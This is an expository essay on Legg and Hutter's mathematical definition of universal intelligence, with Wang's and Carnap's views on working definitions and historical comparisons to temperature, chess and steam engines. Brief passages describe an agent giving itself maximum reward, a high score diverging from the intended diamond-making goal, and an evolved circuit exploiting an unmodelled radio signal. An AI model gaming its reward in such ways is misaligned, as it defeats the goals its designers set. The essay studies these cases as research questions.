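# Universal intelligence as a formal target: whether a mathematical definition can tell us which intelligence to build

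## The question and the terms it uses

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* as a way to rate any machine, however unlike a human. Each machine's score is the sum of its success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. Some researchers also want such a definition to tell them which intelligence to build. The field of artificial intelligence (AI) has never agreed on what it is trying to produce, and several quite different machines could be called "intelligent". A project has to aim at one of them, and the question is whether mathematics can settle which.

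Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), sorts the candidates by what a machine would have to share with a human being.

| Kind of machine | What it shares with a human | Example | Wang's worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and outputs | A simulated brain | Leaves no room for intelligence unlike ours |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | A program that passes for human in conversation | Human behaviour also depends on biology and culture |
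| Capability | Answers to particular hard problems | A system that does jobs people are paid for | People stop calling a problem a sign of intelligence once a computer solves it |
| Function | Separate abilities such as planning or learning | The chapters of an AI textbook | Parts that researchers develop separately do not fit together |
| Principle | One general rule that links a whole history of experience to behaviour | A theory of the ideally rational agent | Intelligence may be too varied for a neat rule |

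Legg and Hutter's definition belongs in the last row. Wang thinks the five rows neither lead to the same result nor describe parts of one whole. He compares them to flight, where "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good aircraft. Success in one row also doesn't carry over to the next. A perfect simulation of a brain would not by itself behave as a person does, because a person's behaviour also comes from having a body and a past.

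### Agents, environments and rewards

The theory describes an agent interacting with an environment. An agent is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is whatever receives that action and sends back some information, called an observation, and a number, called a reward. Then the agent acts again. Legg and Hutter put no limit on what goes on inside the agent, which could be a learning program or a human pressing buttons on a keyboard.

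Their illustration is a guessing game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or zero. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round and an agent that always guesses 2 earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32. An agent that keeps count of past tosses will eventually switch to guessing 2, so unlike the agent that always guesses 1, it does well with either pair of coins. The theory is meant to capture this adaptability.

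The environment sets the goal of the game through its payout rule. If wrong guesses won the dollar, the same fair coins would make a different environment, and 1 would be the worst guess. Legg and Hutter considered other ways to give an agent a goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words does not work well even with a dog. They chose instead to reward the right behaviour, as animal trainers do. The drawback, which they mention when discussing tests on animals, is that a poor score may mean that the agent could not do the task, or only that it never worked out what the task was.

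Value is the total reward that a particular agent can expect to collect in a particular environment. If r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second and so on, then

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …),

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. The total depends a good deal on how long one waits. Take an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 a round and afterwards earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by 936 to 900.

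If the rounds never end, the totals may grow without limit, and then they can't be compared. The usual solution is to discount rewards so that later ones count for less. At a discount of 5 per cent a round, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts as about 0.42 now. But somebody has to choose the rate, and at 5 per cent an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

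### Simplicity as a weight

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can rely only on its past observations, and many hypotheses will fit them. Intelligence tests pose the same problem. When asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next number is 58. The evidence does not favour either answer. People choose 10 because they follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

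Using the razor in a formula requires a measure of simplicity, and the theory uses the length of a computer program in bits. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other when it has the right program. The theory fixes one universal machine as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce it.

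A long string can have low complexity in this sense. For example, a very short program can produce a string of a trillion zeros by printing 0 a trillion times. The string 111010110000010 has no obvious pattern, so a program for it probably has to contain all fifteen digits. That program is still short, but an equally patternless string of a trillion binary digits needs a program about a trillion bits long. Most long strings are of this kind, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. At any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

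Environments also have complexity if they are computable, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far. Computable environments can involve chance. The coin game is computable because a short program can calculate the odds of each flip, even though no program can predict how a fair coin will land.

Occam's razor then becomes a weight that halves with each additional bit of program. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. This weighting is called the universal prior. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces it to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. The prior combines the two by giving all of these hypotheses some weight and the simpler ones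 more.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, so its weight is tiny, even though an agent that does nothing would succeed there.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice one can only approximate it. It also depends on the reference machine. Switching to another universal machine raises no object's complexity by more than the length of a translator program that runs the old machine's programs on the new one. Legg and Hutter expect that length to be small for reasonable machines. A 100-bit translator makes no practical difference to a string whose complexity is a trillion bits, but it could reverse the order of two environments whose programs are 20 or 30 bits long, and environments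 with such short programs carry most of the weight.

### What makes a definition a good one

One may still doubt that the number this formalism produces deserves to be called intelligence. How much that matters depends on what the definition is for. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which states how someone proposes to use it. In a research project, the working definition determines what the researchers are trying to build. He thinks the dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a paper belongs in the journal, but it can't help someone decide what to build, because it covers every row of the table. He adds that even researchers who consider the debate a waste of time have a working definition, which shows in the goals and tests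 they choose.

Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up in 1950 for what he called explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the word "planet" as an easy case. Astronomers kept finding new bodies in orbit around the sun and had no rule for which of them were planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted the rule that a planet orbits the sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition includes eight of the nine familiar planets and excludes Pluto.

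Carnap's first requirement is that the new concept be similar to the old one, but only loosely. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, gives his example of whales, which common sense once counted as fish but which biologists found it useful to classify separately. For intelligence, Wang takes similarity to mean that the definition must include ordinary human beings, allow for non-human intelligence, and exclude a program that sorts lists.

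Mathematics helps most with the second requirement, exactness. Defining intelligence in terms of "mind" or "thinking" only replaces one vague word with another. But Wang points out that even a formal definition needs interpretation before anyone can apply it. Probability, for example, has exact axioms, yet people still disagree about what a probability is.

The third requirement is fruitfulness, which means that a definition should be useful for further work. Wang wants it to guide the choices made in building a system, above all which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. The last requirement is simplicity, which Carnap ranked below the other three, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

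The requirements can conflict, since one definition may be simpler and another more fruitful. Wang expects every choice to be a compromise, with researchers deciding for themselves how much weight to give each requirement. Carnap's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, goes further. It holds that no explication is the correct one, and that whether one serves a purpose better than another can't be settled within either of them. This limits how far mathematics could help someone choose a goal. A proof can establish what follows from a definition, but adopting the definition requires reasons of another kind.

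The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to replacing a concept with a more exact one, writing in 1963 that to do so is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many of the old problems came from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing was lost by dropping them. Applied to intelligence, Strawson's objection would be that a formula, however precise, no longer concerns what people were asking about. An engineer may be able to accept this, because if the machine the formula describes is worth having, it hardly matters whether "intelligent" was the right word for it.

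### Four uses of one formula

A formula for intelligence can serve as a measure, a practical test, a target or a design, and it may work well as one of these but be useless as another. In the coin game, an agent's average winnings per round, such as 50 cents or 25, are a measure. Playing 1,000 rounds and counting the money is a test. "Make an agent that wins as much as possible, whatever the coins" is a target, and "count the heads so far and guess the most common result" is a design.

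A measure gives each agent a number. Hutter prefers this to a definition that sorts agents into intelligent and unintelligent, because intelligence comes in degrees and any cut-off would be arbitrary. Comparing agents is a more modest option. Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that comparing is more basic than measuring, because one may be able to rank some pairs of systems without a scale that covers every system.

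A person can carry out a test in a limited time, but the result only approximates the measure. Over 1,000 rounds with fair coins, the agent that always guesses 1 will usually finish with between $470 and $530, so a difference of ten dollars between two agents is weak evidence that one is better. Legg and Hutter defend the gap between definition and test with the example of randomness. A sequence is random, roughly, if it contains no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so statisticians check for many. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the ideal as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. Wang agrees that a test provides evidence but never conclusive proof. He adds that researchers with different definitions need different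 tests, and that a score on one group's test may mean nothing to another group.

Hutter argues for using a formal definition of intelligence as a target because it would bring the field's larger goals into focus and let researchers compare approaches and judge overall progress. He also proposes to design agents from the definition. Most AI research works from the bottom up, by improving algorithms and widening their range. Hutter would instead derive the agent that does best by the definition, then look for approximations that a real computer can run. His own derivation leads to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. A target does not have to come with a design, since one can know what would count as success without knowing how to achieve it.

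### Intelligent, or worth building

Whether a system is intelligent and whether it is worth building are separate questions, and the answer to either can be yes when the other is no. Wang's sorting program is useful, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter use the same distinction to defend their measure. They argue that an agent with a high score would do well in most simple and moderately complex environments, so it would be powerful and flexible technology whether or not one accepts that the score measures intelligence.

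That is a fair reply to a critic who cares only about the word, but it leaves open whether anyone should want the machine, since a powerful technology with many uses may have bad ones. In a 2018 passage that Wang quotes, Bhatnagar and colleagues complain that there is "no common framework to determine which kinds of AI systems are even desirable". A better measure of how well an agent collects reward would not provide that framework. In the coin game, somebody decided to pay a dollar for correct guesses, and the agent's winnings, however large, are not evidence that this was a good decision.

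## The argument for defining the goal before building

Researchers who want a definition of intelligence before anyone builds the machine usually give some combination of four reasons.

1. Without a precise definition, nobody can reliably measure progress. This is the view of Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and of Hutter.
2. Different definitions lead to different machines, so a project that hasn't stated its goal has still chosen one. Wang makes this argument.
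3. Sciences have leapt forward when someone made a vague concept exact. Hutter has a list of examples.
4. Once researchers know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, what remains is to approximate the solution. Hutter works this way, and MIRI (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chooses its research problems on a similar principle.

Few critics deny that an exact definition would be useful. Most of the disagreement is about whether the definition can come before the machines, or only after people have built and studied many of them. Not every reason for defining the goal first is a reason to define it mathematically. If different definitions lead to different machines, a project should state its goal, but it could do so in plain words. The case for stating it mathematically rests mainly on the history of science and the example of computer chess.

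### Measuring progress

Legg and Veness start from the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. They think the test avoids the problem of defining intelligence. Like Hutter, they want a scale that can measure small improvements instead of a pass or a fail. They believe that without a more precise definition, researchers will have no reliable way to measure progress toward generally intelligent machines. Hutter says the lack of an agreed definition has led to endless circular arguments that have held up the field.

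The history of flight seems to be a counterexample. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, the first post of the newsletter Theories of Intelligence, reports a talk about the Wright brothers by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the inventors of the diffusion models behind many image generators. The brothers started with gliders, then built powered machines that flew tens of feet, soon hundreds, and within a few years tens of miles. They never had to define flight. People who doubted that the machines "really" flew could still see them go further each year. Sohl-Dickstein argued that people can see AI models improve in the same way. Vastola adds that Sohl-Dickstein was mostly complaining about people whose doubts about definitions of general intelligence kept them from seeing any progress.

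The Wright brothers' example shows that progress can be visible without a precise definition, but they had something close to a working definition. Balloons had carried people since 1783 and could stay up for hours, so anyone who judged flight by time in the air would have thought the aircraft of 1903 a step backwards. In a footnote, Vastola describes the brothers' achievement more exactly, as the first engine-powered, heavier-than-air aircraft capable of sustained, controlled flight. That description excludes balloons and gliders without using any mathematics. So a rough description can be enough to measure progress, at least when everyone wants much the same thing.

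AI systems are harder to compare because they can be good at different things. Vastola borrows an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, who imagines rating every Olympian by a single "athletic quotient". An athlete strong enough to lift 500 kilograms is probably too bulky to win at gymnastics. A new athlete who beats an old one in every event is clearly better, but if the new one lifts more and tumbles worse, someone has to decide how much each event counts. The same is true of a program that gets better at mathematics and worse at conversation.

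Legg and Veness are right about these mixed cases, and the universal intelligence formula handles them by giving every environment a fixed weight. But weights can also come from other sources. Wang quotes a 2005 proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, which gives a number without any theory of intelligence. Wang objects that nobody has explained why these problems need intelligence and others don't. That objection matters to a theorist, though it may not matter to an employer.

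### Goals that nobody stated

Suppose a team is building a program for conversation, and a user asks it to multiply two seven-digit numbers. If the team wants human behaviour, the program should hesitate and perhaps get the answer wrong. If the team wants capability, the program should answer correctly at once. If the team wants one general principle of learning, the programmers perhaps shouldn't have given it a multiplication routine at all. Whoever writes that part of the program will choose among these goals, whether or not the team has discussed them. Wang says such conflicts are common even within single projects, and that no technical solution will help when the interpretations of intelligence are incompatible.

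He thinks two familiar images understate the problem. In one, all roads lead to Rome, so brain simulation, practical problem solving and the other approaches are only different routes to the same machine. In the other, the approaches are like the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole, so each approach has a different piece of the answer and someone eventually has to put the pieces together.

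Wang compares human intelligence to Mount Lu, which the eleventh-century Chinese poet Su Shi described as looking like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Both are views of the same mountain, so joining them wouldn't produce the mountain. Wang thinks his five kinds of machine likewise come from five views of human intelligence. Engineers who generalise from different views will make different design decisions, and they can't satisfy all five views equally in one system.

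The metaphor is weaker for exact replicas. An exact replica of the mountain would look right from every side, and an exact replica of a person, with a body and a past, would presumably fit all five definitions. Wang answers that building such a replica would be a different project from AI as people ordinarily understand it. His claim is about projects that copy only some features of human intelligence, as every AI project so far has done.

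The choice of definition can even determine what people predict. Wang's example is superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than humans. If intelligence means the set of problems a system can solve, superintelligence looks almost inevitable, because that set keeps growing for machines and stays about the same for humans. If intelligence means following certain rational principles, people who have built a machine that follows them already understand those principles. The machine may outdo them at particular problems, but on Wang's account it will remain comprehensible. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether superintelligence is coming while expecting the same machines.

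Many researchers would rather pursue whatever turns out to be fruitful and let others decide what to call it. Wang partly agrees, since research can't wait for everyone to accept a definition, and theoretical analysis alone won't produce a consensus. But he thinks vagueness about its goal has harmed the field. AI's founders aimed at machines comparable to the human mind. After ambitious projects such as the General Problem Solver failed to reach their declared goals, most researchers turned to practical problems and separate mental functions, and for a long time they didn't take talk of thinking machines seriously. A leading textbook praised this change as the point at which AI became a science, but Wang thinks it reduced the field's aim to making "smart tools".

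Wang's own account also contains evidence for the other side. He credits the recent revival of the original aim partly to the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which he counts as a product of mainstream AI. Work towards a modest goal can evidently help with a more ambitious one. Wang allows for this, and asks only that a project with several objectives treat one of them as primary.

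### Exactness in the history of science

Hutter's argument for a mathematical definition relies heavily on precedent. He says that making a vague concept exact usually advances a field greatly, and he lists sets, numbers, logic, infinitesimals, energy, infinity, temperature, space, time and the observer. His fullest example is sets. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it did not. This contradiction undermined the foundations of mathematics until mathematicians agreed on axioms that rule out such a set. Hutter thinks that AI research without an agreed foundation is similarly liable to collapse.

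He also answers people who think intelligence is too complicated for a formula by pointing out that very short formulas can have very complicated consequences. Repeatedly replacing a number z with z² + c, for example, produces an endlessly detailed fractal. This is a good reply to the claim that a simple definition of intelligence is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that one exists.

The precedents give less support to the idea that the definition should come first. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and mathematicians got correct results from it for well over a hundred years before anyone replaced its vague infinitesimals with exact definitions. Georg Cantor and others worked with sets for decades before set theory had axioms, and the paradoxes they ran into showed what the axioms had to prevent. Wang concedes that physics, chemistry and biology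 acquired their boundaries gradually, and that a clear definition is desirable but not a precondition for using a concept in research.

MIRI has a better example of theory coming first, which is that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what a computation is before there were electronic computers, and their theory proved useful once those computers were built. But Turing had plenty of examples to work from. People had been doing calculations by hand for centuries, and he based his definition on what a person does with pencil and paper. Someone defining intelligence can study humans and animals, but has no example of the general, non-human kind that the definition is supposed to cover.

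Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes the danger of defining intelligence too early in *My Best and Worst Mistake*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In the 1990s he deliberately refused to define intelligence. He had seen researchers define it as something like logical reasoning, build a simple theorem-prover, and announce that they had implemented intelligence. They had chosen something that accompanies intelligence and pursued that instead of intelligence itself. Yudkowsky expected the answer to have many pieces, so he spent years reading cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology before he proposed any theory. He still thinks this helped him greatly.

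He also counts the refusal among his worst mistakes. It gave him an excuse for sloppy reasoning, and he now thinks he was wrong to believe there could be no mathematics of intelligence. But he doesn't conclude that he should have forced a definition at the start. Nobody can define fire properly without knowing about atoms and molecules. Before people know about them, it is better to call fire "that orangey-bright thing" and keep investigating, as long as they don't base firm conclusions on that description.

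This is one person's recollection, and he acknowledges that readers are hearing from someone who didn't end up in a dead end. But the researchers he criticises already had a definition exact enough to program, which is how they built the wrong thing so quickly. A more exact definition would not have helped them.

### Temperature and the steam engine

Temperature is on Hutter's list, and the philosopher Hasok Chang studies its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, which introduces the book, scientists had to decide what could count as a fixed point and how to compare different instruments before anyone could measure temperature. In a 1693 passage quoted in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he could not find out what the degrees on existing thermometers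 meant and that each workman kept his own standard.

A fixed point is something that always happens at the same temperature, and the boiling of water is an obvious candidate. But checking that water always boils at the same temperature requires a thermometer that already works. The boiling temperature also varies, since water in a very clean, smooth vessel can get several degrees hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils.

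After scientists agreed on the fixed points, they still had to settle the scale between them. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at the other, yet disagree in between. According to Chang's figures, given in the NYU notes, when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water reads 26. To know which is right, one has to know how each liquid expands with heat, and measuring that requires a thermometer one can already trust. Scientists could have defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads. That definition would have been exact, but they would have had no reason to choose mercury over alcohol.

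Scientists made progress in measuring temperature by checking instruments against one another. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the work an ideal heat engine could do, so the definition didn't depend on any particular substance. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so experimenters approximated his scale with gas thermometers and used the theory to correct the readings. Chang calls this sort of process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast's episode with him describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

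Like Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, Thomson's ideal engine can be defined exactly but never built. Hutter can therefore fairly cite temperature as a case where an unreachable ideal guided practical work. But thermometers had been improving for more than a century before Thomson defined temperature, so he knew which readings his definition had to match, at least roughly. There are far fewer measurements to check an early definition of intelligence against.

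The steam engine is harder to reconcile with the view that theory should come first. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of such engines in 1824. In between, engineers greatly improved the engines without any thermodynamics. They measured their progress by how much water an engine could raise for each bushel of coal.

Thermodynamics eventually gave engine builders something that tinkering had not, a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. The limit equals 1 minus the ratio of the colder to the hotter temperature, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, it is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent, however good the workmanship. An engineer who wants more has to use hotter steam or a colder condenser. A good theory of intelligence might set similar limits. But mine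 owners already knew that they wanted water out of their mines, and nobody needed thermodynamics to know what an engine was for. The example supports building before theory when the purpose is that clear, but in AI the purpose is part of what people disagree about.

### Starting with unlimited computation

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from any other. MIRI uses this as an example of someone who lacks the basic concepts for a problem. Faster gears would not have helped Poe, because he did not know what to make them do.

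Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a machine that would play perfectly. It would consider every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. Then it would work backwards to determine whether it could force a win. The rules don't allow a game to go on forever, so the procedure must finish. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side, and 10¹²⁰ for a game of 40 moves each. At a million variations a second, the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

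So Shannon's practical program searches only a few moves ahead and then estimates how good each position is. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with smaller adjustments for things like weak pawns. In his illustration, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Assuming Black replies as well as possible, White's three moves lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

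*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, points out that after Shannon's paper it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The article argues that a solution for an impossibly large computer may still be decades from a practical one, but that someone who can't solve a problem even with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less.

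In Hutter's top-down approach, AIXI is the ideal to approximate, as perfect play is in chess. He hopes that existing AI methods will turn out to approximate AIXI, as limited physical theories approximate more general ones. He also hopes that research starting from the principle will one day converge with research starting from working algorithms.

MIRI imagines having unlimited computing power to find out which problems nobody yet understands. One example is a sealed, indestructible box that asks questions and scores the answers. With enough computing power, a program could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that don't fit what it has seen, and give the answers with the highest predicted score. MIRI credits this solution to Legg and Hutter. Another example is a computer the size of Jupiter that is asked to make as much diamond as possible.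 Its program would have to find the carbon atoms inside its hypotheses, but the hypotheses are programs that it can only run, not inspect. In 2015 MIRI knew of no way to write the diamond-making program for a computer of any size. The exercise shows a difference between getting a high score and making diamonds that is easy to miss.

Chess is a favourable example, however, because Shannon did not have to choose the goal. He picked the game partly because its moves and its aim, checkmate, are "sharply defined". His paper shows how to get from a clear goal to a design, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet have a clear goal. The practical program also needed knowledge that the ideal solution did not supply. Perfect analysis rates a position only as a win, a draw or a loss, and the 9 points for a queen came from players' experience of many games.

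Some readers of MIRI's post doubted the method itself. Jacob Cannell argued in the comments that assuming unlimited computing power can make the right method harder to find. Some video games can have an infinite world because the computation needed to simulate it doesn't depend on its size. A programmer with unlimited computing power would have no reason to look for that technique. Another commenter suspected that the difficulty with diamonds comes from the same assumption. An agent with unlimited computing power can replace all its models of the world with a single exact one, which raises the question of where the diamonds are in that model. A real agent would need several models at different levels of detail and would switch between them.

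Nate Soares, who wrote the post, answered Cannell that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused. That is true, but it doesn't address the worry that the assumption draws researchers' attention to the wrong place. His better reply was that programmers who built expert systems from hand-written rules in the 1970s could also have said that their problems were too messy for theory. Judea Pearl and others then worked out a mathematics for networks of uncertain facts, and a class of improvised methods became obsolete. Cannell responded that Pearl's methods had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing expert systems almost everywhere. Neural networks have spread much further since.

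*Unbounded analysis* supports the method but describes how it can fail. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test would have caught go unnoticed. A theorist may also assume away the difficult part or hide it in a symbol. For example, someone could write a very formal paper about a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and never say how to calculate goodness. To guard against this, the article suggests asking whether one could write out the whole program for an impossibly large computer. That would rule out the "ideal goodness" program but not Shannon's, which he could write out in full.

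### A provisional definition

It seems sensible to choose a working definition of intelligence before choosing how to build it, provided researchers can already tell the possible goals apart. In AI, they have sometimes discovered that two goals were different only by achieving one of them. A definition written in 1950, for example, could easily have centred on chess. Shannon wrote that year that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, and that a successful chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their concept of thinking. People have tended to narrow the concept, and Wang notes that they rarely give credit for exhaustive search, even when it works perfectly.

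One can accept this and still want a definition now, as long as everyone treats it as provisional. Researchers would state their best definition, build a machine that scores well on it, and then look at the cases where the machine does well but still seems to lack what they wanted. Some cases would lead them to change the machine, and others to change the definition. Hutter's position is compatible with this approach. He says that even if no single definition captures everything, the best available formal substitute is worth studying, and that researchers can compare rival formalisations and choose between them.

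Vastola revises a definition in this way, but with a thought experiment instead of a machine. He starts from Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals" and imagines a book that lists the best response to every possible situation. The book would be extremely intelligent by Tegmark's definition, but it would not fit inside the observable universe. Vastola thinks real minds are worth studying because their limited memory, time and energy force them to learn general rules. He therefore adds "under constraints" to the definition.

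MIRI cites a 2002 experiment as a reason to be wary of relying on correction after the fact. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. Instead of using capacitors, as a human designer would have, one solution turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio antenna and picked up the signal of a nearby computer. In a simulation that left out radio waves, the designers would never have noticed this possibility. MIRI accepts that trial and error has produced many useful applications, but thinks it would not be enough for a machine much smarter than its makers. Cannell proposes starting tests long before machines reach that level, on systems with roughly the abilities of children, and keeping the safest designs as the abilities grow. MIRI and Cannell disagree about how much such tests would reveal about a more capable successor.

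Revising the definition too freely is also a danger. If people change it every time a machine satisfies it, AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet," as in the old joke Wang quotes. Scientists working on temperature could check their corrections, because thermometers agreed more closely with one another as they improved. Tests of intelligence might converge in the same way, which would be good evidence that they measure the same thing. If Wang is right about Mount Lu, the tests won't converge, and each group of researchers will improve its definition of a different thing.

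Writing the provisional definition as mathematics is useful even if the definition is wrong, because other people can work out exactly what follows from it. *Unbounded analysis* treats AIXI as a turning point in AI safety research partly for this reason. AIXI was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, so critics could for the first time say precisely how such an agent's aims would differ from those of its makers. They could not have done this with the definition "ability to accomplish complex goals", because nobody can calculate from those words what an agent would do.

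## Legg and Hutter's definition, step by step

### Seventy definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter started from existing definitions of intelligence. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. The definitions often treat intelligence as a property of an individual that interacts with its surroundings, and relate it to the individual's success at some goal and to how well the individual adapts when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

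Some of the definitions fit this sentence easily. The psychologist Robert Sternberg thinks of intelligence as skill at getting whatever one wants out of life, which might be good grades or a career in basketball. Others list abilities, such as the reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning mentioned in a statement signed by 52 experts. Legg and Hutter leave such abilities out because they regard intelligence as the effect of having them, and a machine might get the same effect from abilities that humans lack. They are more critical of Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", since it requires a further definition of abstract thinking.

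Howard Gardner's definition counts only problems and products that some culture values, and another psychologist, Stoddard, includes "social value" in his list. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence version keeps the goals but drops the condition that anybody value them. That might not matter if the sentence only described how people use a word, but Legg and Hutter wrote in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) that it also describes "what we want to achieve in machines", so they intended it as a target from early on.

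The definitions also differ in how they treat time. Is a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, more intelligent than an adult, who knows a lot but may learn more slowly? Legg and Hutter think that solving a hard problem immediately is mostly a sign of experience, and that solving it after a very long time may only require trying every possible answer. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows.

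### From the sentence to the formula

The goals in the sentence become rewards, and achieving them becomes collecting a large total. As the coin game showed, the environment gives the rewards and so determines the goal. The formula must also weigh early rewards against late ones. A fixed discount rate doesn't work, because for any rate, some task requires the agent to look further ahead than that rate allows. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

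Legg and Hutter's solution is to admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which leaves the timing of rewards to each environment. One environment might give 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Another might give nothing for a thousand rounds and then the whole reward at once. Legg points out in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) that the full set of environments therefore contains every possible preference between early and late rewards, so nobody has to choose one.

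The limit looks artificial if the environment is the real universe, where nothing guarantees that it holds. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe doesn't contain rewards. A reward is an interpretation of what has happened, like the pain of touching something hot, and a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. But they don't want the agent to control its rewards, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to a human taking drugs. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment.

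The "wide range of environments" becomes the set of all computable environments. A larger set would include environments with no finite description. No computer could test an agent in those, and most would have no structure for an agent to learn.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so the formula can't give them all equal weight. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter use the universal prior instead, so that agents that apply Occam's razor do well on average, even if applying it sometimes leads them to do badly.

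Their example is a game with twenty $10 notes on a table. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a dozen rounds any sensible player will say yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer. The universal prior generally supports this judgment, because a program for the game with the shooting needs extra bits to describe the exception in round 13, and those bits lower its weight.

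With these parts, the definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π (pi) is the agent and Υ(π) (capital upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and μ (mu) is one of them. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and Σ denotes a sum. In words, an agent's universal intelligence is the sum, over all computable environments with bounded reward, of each environment's weight times the agent's expected total reward in it.

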